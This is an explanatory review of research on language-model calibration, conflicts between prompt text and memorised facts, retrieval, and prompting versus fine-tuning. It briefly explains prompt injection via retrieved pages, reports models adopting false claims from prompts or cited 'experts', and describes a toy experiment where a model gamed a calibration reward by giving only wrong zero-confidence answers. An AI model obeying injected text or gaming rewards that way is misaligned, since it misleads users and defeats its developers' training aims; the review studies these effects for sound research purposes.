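$$\text{confidence} = P(w_1 w_2 \ldots w_N)^{1/N}$$

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, their product is 0.43 and the confidence, calculated as their geometric mean, is 0.76. Both numbers measure how likely the model was to produce that exact wording. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, but the probability is split between them, so each wording can have a low probability even when the model almost always gives that answer.

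Self-consistency avoids that problem by randomly sampling several answers to the same question. The most common answer becomes the final one, and its share of the samples is the confidence. Si and colleagues used ten samples, so seven matching answers gave a confidence of 0.7. Ten samples also take about ten times as much computation as one.

A user can also ask the model to state its confidence in words or numbers. This takes little extra computation and works when a company doesn't reveal token probabilities, but the numbers tend to bunch together. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to choose among ten confidence levels, and it chose one of the two highest for over 80% of trivia questions.

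### How well did GPT-3's scores work?

Si and colleagues tested the first two methods on code-davinci-002, using questions it had to answer from memory. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, gives the Brier score of a baseline whose confidence in every answer equals the model's average accuracy.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | Brier, constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
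| Natural Questions | Probability | 40.5% | 0.189 | 0.233 | 0.241 |
| | Self-consistency | 40.2% | 0.143 | 0.201 | 0.240 |
| TriviaQA | Probability | 73.8% | 0.038 | 0.159 | 0.193 |
| | Self-consistency | 73.2% | 0.119 | 0.165 | 0.196 |
| HotpotQA (two-step questions) | Probability | 29.8% | 0.250 | 0.235 | 0.209 |
| | Self-consistency | 28.5% | 0.207 | 0.199 | 0.204 |

Neither method was consistently better. Most of the error was overconfidence, which was worst where the model was least accurate. On HotpotQA, GPT-3's probabilities had a worse Brier score than the dummy, which gave the average accuracy as its confidence for every answer. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody knows the average accuracy before testing, but it shows how much overconfidence can worsen the score. Part of the error may come from the grading, because Si and colleagues required an exact match with the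 reference answer and so counted a correct answer in different words as a confident mistake.

GPT-3 was still better calibrated than the supervised baseline, a small BERT model that searched for passages before answering. The baseline had an ECE of 0.294 on Natural Questions and 0.331 on TriviaQA without retraining. GPT-3 with Natural Questions demonstrations had an ECE of 0.016 on TriviaQA, slightly lower than with demonstrations from TriviaQA itself.

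More demonstrations raised accuracy on Natural Questions but did not steadily improve calibration:

| Demonstrations | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 38.3% | 38.8% | 40.5% | 42.8% |
| ECE | 0.117 | 0.134 | 0.244 | 0.189 | 0.134 |

Some of the change in calibration may depend on which examples each prompt happened to contain. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) averaged results over ten runs and still found no single pattern. With LLaMA 30B on film reviews, one demonstration raised accuracy from 61% to 93% but also raised expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.083 to 0.163. At 93% accuracy, a model can be overconfident by at most 0.07 on average, so LLaMA must have been mainly underconfident. With eight demonstrations, ECE was back down to 0.080. On commonsense questions with written explanations, ECE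 rose from 0.048 to 0.289 and stayed high.

### Answering only when confident

Selective answering means that a system accepts its most confident answers and passes the rest to a person or a slower method. Si and colleagues ranked the answers by confidence and measured accuracy at the top of the list:

| Answers accepted | GPT-3, Natural Questions | GPT-3, TriviaQA | Supervised baseline, Natural Questions |
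|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40.5% | 73.8% | 36.1% |
| Top half | 58.8% | 88.5% | 41.9% |
| Top tenth | 83.1% | 95.4% | 60.1% |

The GPT-3 figures use token probabilities. If GPT-3 answered 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and a user accepted the 100 answers with the highest probabilities, about 83 of those would be right, and the user would have to check the other 900. A user who needed 90% accuracy could accept somewhat less than half of the TriviaQA answers, but even the top tenth of the Natural Questions answers would not be accurate enough.

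Self-consistency had a lower ECE on Natural Questions, but its most confident tenth of answers was only 77.0% accurate. Ten samples give at most ten levels of confidence, so many questions probably tied at full agreement. Selecting the most confident answers depends only on the order of the scores, and a correction can greatly lower ECE without changing that order.

The size of the confidence scores matters when a deployed system has to decide whether to accept each answer as it arrives. Suppose a mistake costs £20 and a check costs £2. Accepting an answer with a probability $p$ of being right costs an average of £$20(1 - p)$, so accepting is cheaper than checking when $p$ is above 0.9. If answers scored just above 0.9 are really right 70% of the time, each accepted answer costs £6 on average, three times the price of a check. The user can avoid this by choosing the threshold on a labelled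 sample instead of treating the scores as accurate probabilities.

### Fine-tuning on fifty examples

A user with a few dozen labelled examples could also fine-tune a model on them. In *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared the options on Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model with 783 million weights. They prompted it with three demonstrations, fine-tuned it, or combined the two by fine-tuning it on prompts that contained demonstrations. Most tasks had 50 training examples, and the one on party manifestos had 800.

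Each cell gives the score, then the ECE. The score is accuracy for sentence inference and F1 averaged over the classes for the rest.

| Task | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference (3 labels) | 52.2 / 0.351 | 61.6 / 0.316 | 63.9 / 0.280 |
| Film reviews (5) | 37.6 / 0.183 | 46.3 / 0.403 | 47.1 / 0.360 |
| Party manifestos (8) | 13.0 / 0.476 | 35.8 / 0.201 | 37.6 / 0.214 |
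| Hate speech (3) | 40.1 / 0.271 | 58.0 / 0.354 | 59.5 / 0.193 |

Fine-tuning always raised the score, but it made calibration worse on two of the four tasks. A model can easily fit fifty labels exactly, and the training loss keeps falling as the probabilities it assigns to those labels approach 1, whether or not it will be right on new text. Li and colleagues recommend fine-tuning for tasks that are new to the model, and prompting with a correction for tasks covered in its earlier training. The hate-speech results fit this advice only when fine-tuning includes demonstrations.

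The table leaves out three two-label tasks because some published calibration errors for such tasks are impossible. Li and colleagues report an ECE of 0.915 for prompting on film reviews with two labels, with 95% accuracy. With two labels, the chosen one always has at least half of the probability, so the error at that accuracy could not be much above 0.5. The fault may not affect the other tasks, but it is a reason to treat small differences with caution.

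They also tried self-ensembling, which runs one model on several versions of a prompt and combines the probabilities. The version that worked best takes each label's highest probability in any run and rescales the results to add up to 1. If one run gives two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the maxima are 0.9 and 0.4. After rescaling, the first label's probability is 0.69, lower than the plain average of 0.75. Across methods, self-ensembling cut ECE by 43% on average. Taking maxima tends to flatten the probabilities, so it suits an overconfident model but could worsen the calibration of an underconfident one.

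Batch calibration, which Zhou and colleagues designed to remove label bias, improved confidence estimates even more in some cases. It lowered the ECE of prompting from 0.351 to 0.043 on sentence inference and from 0.476 to 0.072 on manifestos. But on a banking task where the model had to judge whether each of many possible intents applied, it cut the F1 score from 40 to 12, presumably because most of the right answers were "no" and the method pushed predictions towards an even split between "yes" and "no".

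### What instruction tuning and reasoning training do

Base models, which companies rarely offer to users, may be the best calibrated. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran over 650 tests on models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families. They put five demonstrations in each prompt, sampled 50 answers per question and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They measured a model's confidence as the share of its answers that fell in the largest group. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including ones with under a billion weights. Many of the instruction-tuned models were not, and most of those were overconfident.

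The training objectives offer an explanation. Take a question type where answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and let $q$ be the probability that the model answers A. Pretraining minimises

$$-0.6 \ln q - 0.4 \ln(1 - q)$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.6$, so the model does best by matching the real frequencies. Reinforcement learning that rewards right answers maximises

$$0.6\,q + 0.4\,(1 - q) = 0.4 + 0.2\,q$$

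which is highest at $q = 1$. The trained model would give answer A every time, and its samples would agree completely while it was right 60% of the time.

In one set of related Mistral models, the version with only supervised fine-tuning stayed better calibrated than the one that also had preference training, which fits this explanation. But Zhang and colleagues found that Alpaca, which had supervised instruction tuning, was less calibrated than its base model, LLaMA. They used the probabilities of answer tokens instead of sampled answers, so the two results may not conflict. It is safest to assume that any further training can damage calibration.

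Chain of thought also disrupted calibration, sometimes by making models underconfident. When base models reasoned before answering GSM8K problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but many individual samples made mistakes and reached wrong answers. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model can be calibrated in this sense only if it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing, which it usually can't do for a long calculation.

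Yoon and colleagues asked models to state their confidence and got a more favourable result for reasoning models. They compared six reasoning models with instruction-tuned counterparts on six datasets, and the reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 cases. On TriviaQA, GLM-Z1 had an ECE of 0.029, compared with 0.084 for GLM-4. The published figures for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, are identical in every column, almost certainly because of a copying error, so at least six of the 36 cases are doubtful. When the researchers removed the alternatives and second thoughts from another model's reasoning, its ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161, while its accuracy hardly changed.

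These reasoning models did better than an instruction-tuned model but could still be overconfident, and they rarely stated a confidence below 55%. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes systematic overconfidence in models trained by rewarding checkable answers. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. The average stated confidence for those answers was about 98%, but only about 82% of them were right. A system that accepted every answer with a confidence of 90% or more would have let most of the mistakes through. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

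Forecasts of success on very hard problems can be much further off. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. The model estimated its chance of resolving them at 61.7% on average, but it resolved 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.092 it would have scored by forecasting 10.3% every time. It still tended to give higher chances to the conjectures it went on to resolve, so its forecasts had some value for choosing which problems to try first.

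More reasoning helps up to a point. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time. Brier scores also improve when a model gets more answers right, so the differences between models are not all due to calibration.

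Developers can train for calibration directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state a confidence $q$ with its answer and subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward, where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not:

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

With the Brier penalty, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns the highest expected reward, $p^2$, when the model's stated confidence $q$ equals $p$. The reward therefore favors both accurate confidence and correct answers. A logarithmic penalty also favors accurate confidence, but it can make a deliberately wrong answer score better than a real attempt at a hard question. At $p = 0.3$, the best expected reward for a real attempt is −0.31, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. In a toy experiment, the model trained with the logarithmic penalty gave only wrong answers with zero confidence, which made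 it perfectly calibrated. The model trained with the Brier penalty was 34% accurate with an ECE of 0.02.

### Can a prompt repair the confidence?

Demonstrations of careful reasoning can improve calibration in models that don't reason at length by themselves. Yoon and colleagues put three examples of a reasoning model working through trivia questions in the prompts of three instruction-tuned models. Calibration improved on both datasets and all three measures. On a set of unambiguous factual questions, GLM-4's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.338 to 0.126, and the other two models' ECE fell by about 0.04 to 0.05. The baseline was weak, since GLM-4 had an ECE of 0.246 on the same questions in the main comparison, but with the demonstrations all three models also beat their results from that comparison. Similar demonstrations lowered accuracy in the reasoning models that Wang, Liang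 and colleagues tested, so this method is best kept for non-reasoning models.

Yoon and colleagues also tried more elaborate requests for confidence, including one that has the model list several candidate answers first, but the instruction-tuned models were still less well calibrated than the reasoning models. The wording of the request also has some effect. In *Look It Up* (2025), the scores that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet gave under two equivalent wordings had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 over 100 questions. That suggests the ranking of answers by confidence is fairly stable, but the correlation would be just as high if one wording raised every score by 10 points, so it is safer to keep the same wording after choosing a threshold.

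*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that sampling answers across several paraphrases of a question improves calibration on question-answering tasks. An answer that stays the same when the question is reworded deserves more confidence than one that appears only with the original phrasing, and repeatedly sampling a single prompt can't distinguish the two.

A user with labelled data can correct the model's scores after it produces them. The usual method, temperature scaling, uses one number to make all the probabilities more or less extreme. Zhang and colleagues found that it didn't fix the scores of prompted models. Scaling-binning worked better. It fits a curve from confidence to accuracy, divides the results into bins and gives every answer in a bin the same corrected score. For LLaMA-2 7B on film reviews, it lowered the average ECE from 0.099 to 0.010. A curve fitted once for each number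 of demonstrations worked as well there as one fitted to each exact prompt, so a user could swap examples without refitting the curve. But this kind of correction can reach a low ECE by giving most answers nearly the same score, so it is worth checking that the most confident answers are still more accurate than the rest.

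## Can facts in the prompt correct what a model has memorised?

A model can be confident in an answer that is out of date. If its training data ended in 2025, it should be nearly certain that Argentina are the men's football world champions, but Spain beat them in the 2026 final. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) uses this example to introduce context-memory conflict, where text in the prompt contradicts what a model learned in training. Adding the new result to the prompt will usually correct the answer, but models often follow false information in the prompt too.

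### Swapping the answer in a passage

To test factuality, Si and colleagues gave GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) passages that contradicted answers it had memorised. Of about 36,000 questions from Natural Questions, they kept the 21,188 that the model answered correctly without a passage. They then replaced the answer in each supporting passage with another of the same type, such as one person's name with another's, and asked the questions again.

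They did the same with questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and tried two older GPT-3 models. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Questions | Kept the old answer | Gave the passage's answer | Gave some other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Natural Questions | 4.5 | 85.4 | 10.2 |
| GPT-3 | SQuAD | 7.1 | 84.8 | 8.1 |
| text-davinci-001 (175 billion weights) | Natural Questions | 7.2 | 57.9 | 34.9 |
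| text-curie-001 (6.7 billion) | Natural Questions | 14.8 | 40.0 | 45.2 |
| T5, fine-tuned (770 million) | Natural Questions | 20 | 33 | 47 |

The older davinci model rarely stuck to the answer it had memorised. Its main problem was giving an answer that matched neither its memory nor the prompt.

The prompt made the task easier for GPT-3. All 16 demonstrations contained an altered passage, a question and the altered answer, so they showed GPT-3 that it should answer from the passage rather than from memory. The 85.4% is therefore better evidence of how well a prompt can get GPT-3 to follow a passage than of what it would do by default. The fine-tuned T5 had no such demonstrations. Some of GPT-3's original answers may also have been lucky guesses, which are presumably easier to overturn than memorised answers.

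### Finding the right passage

Users don't usually have the right passage, so in retrieval-augmented generation, search software looks for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Si and colleagues did this with Wikipedia passages. The last row gives the retriever's recall, which is how often the ten passages it found included the answer. All figures are percentages.

| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
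|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no passages | 40.6 | 73.6 | 20.2 |
| Accuracy with five passages | 43.3 | 75.6 | 31.7 |
| Accuracy with ten passages | 44.2 | 76.0 | 34.0 |
| Recall with ten passages | 70.5 | 75.1 | 57.7 |

Retrieval always helped, but on Natural Questions it added only 3.6 points, bringing the score to 44.2%, even though the answer was in the prompt 70.5% of the time. GPT-3 answered at most 63% of those questions correctly (44.2 ÷ 70.5), even if it got all the others wrong. In the swap test, it had a single relevant passage and demonstrations of how to use it. On Natural Questions, it had to find the answer among ten passages, and the demonstrations contained no passages because they wouldn't fit. Exact-match grading may also have missed some right answers. The gain was largest on SQuAD, where the retrieved passages contained the answer least often but GPT-3 also knew the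 fewest answers without retrieval.

Retrieval has similarly uneven effects on a more recent reasoning model. *CheckRLM* (2026) reports that it raised QwQ-32B's exact-match score from 4.6% to 24.2% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and from 29.0% to 42.2% on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions. On another multi-step set, the score rose only from 7.4% to 10.0%.

HotpotQA questions need two facts, as in "Where was the director of this film born?" Si and colleagues used questions that other researchers had already split into two simpler ones, and added parts of the solution to the prompt:

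| Prompt | Whole question correct | First sub-question correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations | 18.0% | 40.1% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 25.2% | 30.3% |
| The same, plus the first sub-question | 30.0% | 44.2% |
| The same, plus the first sub-question and its answer | 44.3% | – |

Giving GPT-3 the first sub-question raised its score by about 5 points, and giving it the answer as well raised it by another 14. So the missing fact held GPT-3 back more than the missing plan. Even with this help, it got fewer than half of the questions right, because it still had to recall the second fact. When Si and colleagues asked the second sub-question separately, GPT-3 answered 43.3% correctly, almost the same as its score on the full questions with this help.

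### A model that accepts corrections also accepts errors

The altered passages in the swap test were false, so GPT-3 was repeating misinformation each time it succeeded. Newer models also repeat false statements from the prompt. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 factual questions, mostly about creative works, and put one sentence with a wrong answer before each. In a second test, each model first answered the question, then read that a new source disagreed. In a third, on 100 of the questions, the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model gave the wrong answer from the prompt.

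| Model | Wrong sentence only | After answering, obscure subjects | After answering, popular subjects | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |

Ignorance doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence in the prompt, although the models were right only 40% to 62% of the time without it, and following it is reasonable when you don't know the answer. In a version of the test that reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer, it followed the false sentence on 98.2% of the questions it had answered correctly and 98.3% of those it had answered incorrectly.

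The warning worked well for three of the models. But telling a model to distrust the document would also stop it from using a true correction, so the user has to know beforehand which source is better.

Telling a model whether to rely on its own knowledge or on the prompt doesn't always work. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to answer multiple-choice questions from its own knowledge. Its accuracy was 89.2% when an accompanying passage matched that knowledge, 71.8% when the passage made an implausible claim, and 33.7% when the passage made a plausible one. The plausible passages came from datasets where a question has more than one defensible answer, so the answers that broke the instruction weren't necessarily false. When told instead to rely only on the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with ones that matched its own knowledge.

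That second failure is a problem for language-model judges, which have to compare a reply with a reference answer even when the reference conflicts with what they have memorised. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes marked a reply wrong for contradicting the facts, even though the reply matched the passage, as the task required.

Retrieved text can also stop a model from noticing that a question is faulty. According to *IRB* (2026), models that could recognise a false premise from memory often tried to answer anyway when given accurate retrieved text. They did better when the text was obviously irrelevant, apparently because they ignored it. However, irrelevant text can still do harm in general by changing a model's answers.

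*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models objected to users' false claims less often when the user wanted information than when the user asked them to check the claim. The models had access to the knowledge needed to spot the error in both cases, but didn't always use it.

### When is it reasonable to defer?

A claim in the prompt can change a model's answer even when it offers no evidence. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions in five languages, saying who had chosen a particular wrong option. Attributing the choice to "a subject expert" overturned 41.1% of the answers that four models had got right, compared with 12.5% for "most people". The rate for the expert claim ranged from 17% for GPT-5.4 to 66% for Gemma 4 31B. When the sentence said the expert had chosen the correct option, accuracy reached 84.9%,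 compared with 49.2% with no claim.

Deferring to an expert isn't irrational for a model that is wrong half the time. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model gives its own answer $Y$ a probability of 80% and each other option about 2.2%. A source that is right with probability $r$, and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, chooses $X$. The odds of $X$ to $Y$ become

$$\frac{0.022}{0.80} \times \frac{r}{(1 - r)/9}$$

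If a source is right 20% of the time, the odds favouring its answer over the model's are about 0.06 to 1, so the model should keep its answer. It should also do so at 50%, where the odds are 0.25 to 1. At 90%, the odds are about 2.25 to 1, so the model should switch even though it was fairly sure.

Ravikiran and Vohra also stated the source's reliability in some prompts. Gemma switched from a right answer to the source's wrong one 1.3% of the time when the stated reliability was 20%, 8.8% at 50% and 58.6% at 90%, roughly as this calculation suggests it should. Qwen3-32B switched about 27% of the time regardless of the stated reliability, which is hard to defend. GPT-5.4 switched 7% to 10% of the time. All the models had to answer with a single letter, with reasoning turned off where possible, so they might resist more if they could work through the question.

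Even a model that weighs sources perfectly will be misled if a source's stated reliability is false. It can't check from the prompt alone whether an "expert" cited there exists.

### Which answers resist

In Jeripity Venkata's second test, models kept their answers about popular subjects more often than their answers about obscure ones. This is encouraging, because a model is more likely to be right about popular subjects. But the pattern doesn't hold in every model. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 open models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". In 17 of them, the model gave the memorised capital clearly more often for countries that people write about more. Qwen3-32B, the largest, showed no such pattern.

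In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, larger models generally relied on memorised facts more than smaller ones did. This seems to contradict Si and colleagues, whose larger models followed the passage more often. The difference may come from the prompts. Si and colleagues used demonstrations that taught the models to follow the passage, and larger models learn better from demonstrations. Fouilhé and colleagues used no demonstrations. They also included facts that small models had never learned, such as who wrote a particular book, so some small models had no memorised answer that conflicted with the passage.

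Changing only how the prompt asked for the capital also changed the share of memorised answers, by up to 95 percentage points in Qwen3-14B. Replacing the bare false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made the false answer more likely in all 31 models. Writing a correction as a full passage should therefore make a model more likely to accept it, but the same is true of a false claim.

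The facts that most need updating, those that change over time, may be especially hard to correct. Training data from different years can give different answers, which leaves a model with conflicting memories. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), based on a keynote talk, studies these conflicts separately from conflicts with the prompt. Jeripity Venkata cites earlier work by Marjanović and colleagues in which changeability predicted resistance to correction better than popularity did, though the correlation was weak (magnitude 0.27). In his own test, he found no effect from how often people edited a subject's Wikidata entry, but most of his facts were stable ones, such as who directed a film.

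A model's own earlier answer can also make it less likely to accept a correction. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B a short correct note after it had answered a question wrongly. The model corrected 80% of its wrong answers when its earlier reply was not in the prompt, but only 23% when it was. Keeping the reply in the prompt also made the model less likely to abandon a right answer after seeing a wrong note. So if a model doesn't change its answer when a user corrects it in a long conversation, starting a new conversation with the right fact may work better.

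### Does repeating a fact make it more persuasive?

If a model treated each repetition as new evidence, enough repetitions would overturn any answer. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, show why this doesn't happen. Let $g(N)$ be the model's raw score for the repeated answer minus its score for the original one after $N$ repetitions. They prove that, under certain conditions, $g(N)$ settles at a limit:

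$$g(N) \to g(\infty)$$

No number of repetitions will change the answer if the limit is negative, but with a positive limit the answer changes eventually, and sometimes at once.

Repeating a claim in the prompt adds little after the first few copies, because attention takes a weighted average of earlier tokens instead of adding them up. In a simplified case where the question and every copy of the claim get equal weight, ten copies have 91% of the total and a thousand have 99.9%.

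The proof assumes an unlimited context window, but tests on six open models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights gave similar results. The estimated limit predicted whether 1,000 repetitions would change an answer about 80% to 86% of the time on average. An argument or a coherent passage may still change an answer that repetition does not, but Hu and colleagues did not test this. Sun and colleagues found that repeating a passage a few times made models follow it more closely when the task required that, and did less harm than a written explanation to tasks that required the model's own knowledge.

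### Why untrusted text can mislead a model

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question, retrieved web pages and earlier replies as one sequence of tokens, and any of them can affect its answer. Markers separate the parts, and developers train models to give some parts priority over others. But the model learns this priority in the same way as its other behaviour, and nothing in the network guarantees it. The model doesn't receive instructions and data through separate inputs, as a database can when it takes a command and a customer's name separately so that it never runs the name as a command.

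Untrusted text can supply false facts, and it can also change what the model does. If a retrieved page contains a sentence that reads like an instruction, the model may follow it, even though the user only wanted a summary of the page. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Training a model to ignore retrieved text would prevent it but make retrieval useless. Sun and colleagues warn that methods for making models rely more on the prompt could increase the risk.

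Ni's results suggest that labelling the parts of a prompt may not protect much against false claims. Moving the same claim between the developer's message and the user's, while keeping it before the question, changed the error rate by only a few points. These results come from one model, and the text made claims about answers instead of giving instructions, so models may separate the two sources better in other situations. Still, relying on the model alone would be unwise. A system that reads untrusted pages should have few permissions, and a person or a separate program should approve any action that would be hard to undo.

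### When to supply facts instead of training them in

Supplying facts in the prompt is usually better than training the model on them when the facts change often, when users need to see the source, or when someone may later have to remove them. A price list can change every day without retraining, and deleting a document keeps it out of future prompts. Models can also use a fact from the prompt in ways they often can't use one learned in training, such as inferring "B is A" from "A is B".

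*MedMeta* (2026) tested models on writing the conclusions of meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. Supplying the studies improved every model's score, by about 9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and over 40% for the Gemma models, while training models further on medicine brought only modest gains. That training may not have covered the same studies, so the comparison doesn't show whether facts are more useful in the prompt than in training. When the researchers planted misinformation in the supplied text, every model included it in its conclusions.

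Whether retrieval is worthwhile depends on how often it supplies wrong text. Let $a$ be a model's accuracy with correct passages, $b$ its accuracy with wrong ones and $k$ its accuracy with none. If a share $s$ of the passages are wrong, retrieval raises overall accuracy when

$$s < \frac{a - k}{a - b}$$

In *RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B scored 42.3% on multiple-choice exam questions with no documents, 98.6% with correct ones and 27% with factually corrupted ones. Retrieval would therefore help this model until about 79% of the documents were wrong. If a stronger model scored 90% without documents but had the same scores with them, the limit would be 12%. A model that already knows more therefore needs more accurate documents for retrieval to help.

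Real limits will usually be lower, because Yang and colleagues wrote their documents from the exam questions, so the correct documents stated the answers outright. They also found that a model's accuracy without documents didn't predict how well it would perform with corrupted ones, so users have to test this directly. One way is to ask each of a set of questions with known answers three times, with the correct passage, an altered passage and an unrelated one. The correct passage shows whether the model uses what it is given. If the model nearly always repeats the answer in the altered passage, someone must check the documents before they reach the prompt. The unrelated passage shows whether the model can still answer, or decline to answer, when the search fails.

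## Given the same data, does prompting or fine-tuning generalise better?

A developer with 500 labelled examples can put them in every prompt or fine-tune the model on them once. Neither method generalises better in every fair comparison. Prompting has done better when the model must draw a conclusion that the data imply but don't state, and fine-tuning when it must learn a pattern from many examples like those it will face later. Early studies were harder to interpret, largely because they used different models for the two methods.

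### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison should apply prompting and fine-tuning to the same model, using the same examples. The tests of GPT-3 against small supervised models met neither condition.

Both methods also need careful tuning. Prompting requires choosing a wording and an order of demonstrations, and fine-tuning requires choosing a learning rate and a number of epochs (passes through the training data). Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, point out that some studies that favoured prompting had fine-tuned their models only briefly. Yin and colleagues used one epoch, and Awadalla and colleagues used two to five. In Ghosh and colleagues' tests, the best results typically came after about 7 epochs for Llama 2 models and 37 for Llama 3 models.

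The measure must mean the same thing for both methods, so they can't be compared by their average loss on correct text. Suppose a prompted model has a loss of 1.0 on grammatical sentences and 0.9 on ungrammatical ones, while a fine-tuned model has losses of 1.5 and 2.5. The prompted model has the lower loss on grammatical sentences, but only the fine-tuned model assigns them a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. Making each model choose between right and wrong answers avoids this problem.

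Finally, the test data should be new to the model, because knowledge from pretraining may help one method more than the other.

### How early comparisons fell short

The title of Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, announces a clear winner. They fine-tuned T0, a model with 11 billion weights, by learning a few vectors that rescale the numbers passing through the network and leaving the original weights alone. Each of nine datasets supplied 20 to 70 training examples. These are the median accuracies:

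| Model | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion weights | Few-shot prompting | 66.6% |
| T0, 11 billion weights | Zero-shot prompting | 66.9% |
| T0, 11 billion weights | Fine-tuning | 72.4% |

T0 did as well as GPT-3 without seeing any examples, because its developers had already fine-tuned it on a large mixture of other tasks. The comparison with GPT-3 therefore partly reflects the models' different starting points. The training examples also differed, because nobody outside OpenAI knew which ones GPT-3 had received. Liu and colleagues also tried few-shot prompts on T0 itself, and these did worse than zero-shot prompts. This result favours fine-tuning on the same model, but T0 was a poor candidate for few-shot prompting because its earlier training had prepared it to answer without demonstrations.

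*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) fixed the most obvious faults. It used the same OPT models for both methods, with 16 examples each, and repeated the test with ten sets of examples. The models were given sentence-inference examples from RTE or MNLI and were then tested on the part of HANS where both sentences contain the same words. The table shows fine-tuning's lead on HANS in percentage points.

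| OPT model | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion weights | 12 | 9 |
| 13 billion | 11 | 8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

This was strong evidence that fine-tuning doesn't inevitably generalise worse than prompting, but weaker evidence that it generalises better. When prompted with MNLI examples, most of the models scored close to chance on HANS, so fine-tuning was being compared with a method that these models could barely use. Mosbach and colleagues also conclude that fine-tuning did better with the 30-billion model, although the table shows a tie. They probably based that conclusion on other results, for which they selected the best version of each model by its accuracy on HANS. A user can't do this without labelled examples of the new kind of data. As few as 50 were enough to pick a good version, but someone with that many could also train on them.

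OPT's context window of 2,048 tokens also limited prompting. Even 32 RTE examples did not fit, whereas the larger fine-tuned models kept improving up to 128 examples.

Ghosh and colleagues also object to the measure Mosbach and colleagues used, which counted an answer as right if the right label was more probable than the wrong one. The objection seems overstated, because Ghosh and colleagues used almost the same test when they repeated the comparison on MNLI.

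### The reversal curse

Fine-tuning can teach a model a fact in one direction only. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Reversal Curse* with facts about invented celebrities, which could not have appeared in the pretraining data. After training on sentences like "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", a model can complete the sentence with the film when given the name. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) reports that when the model is given the film instead, the right name is no more likely than a random word.

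The training loss helps explain why. For a name $A$ followed by a description $B$, training minimises

$$-\log P_\theta(B \mid A)$$

but the reversed question depends on $P_\theta(A \mid B)$. The rules of probability connect the two, but nothing in the loss makes the network respect that connection. If the sentence is in the prompt, the task is much easier. The model can match the description in the question with the same description earlier in the prompt and pick up the name next to it.

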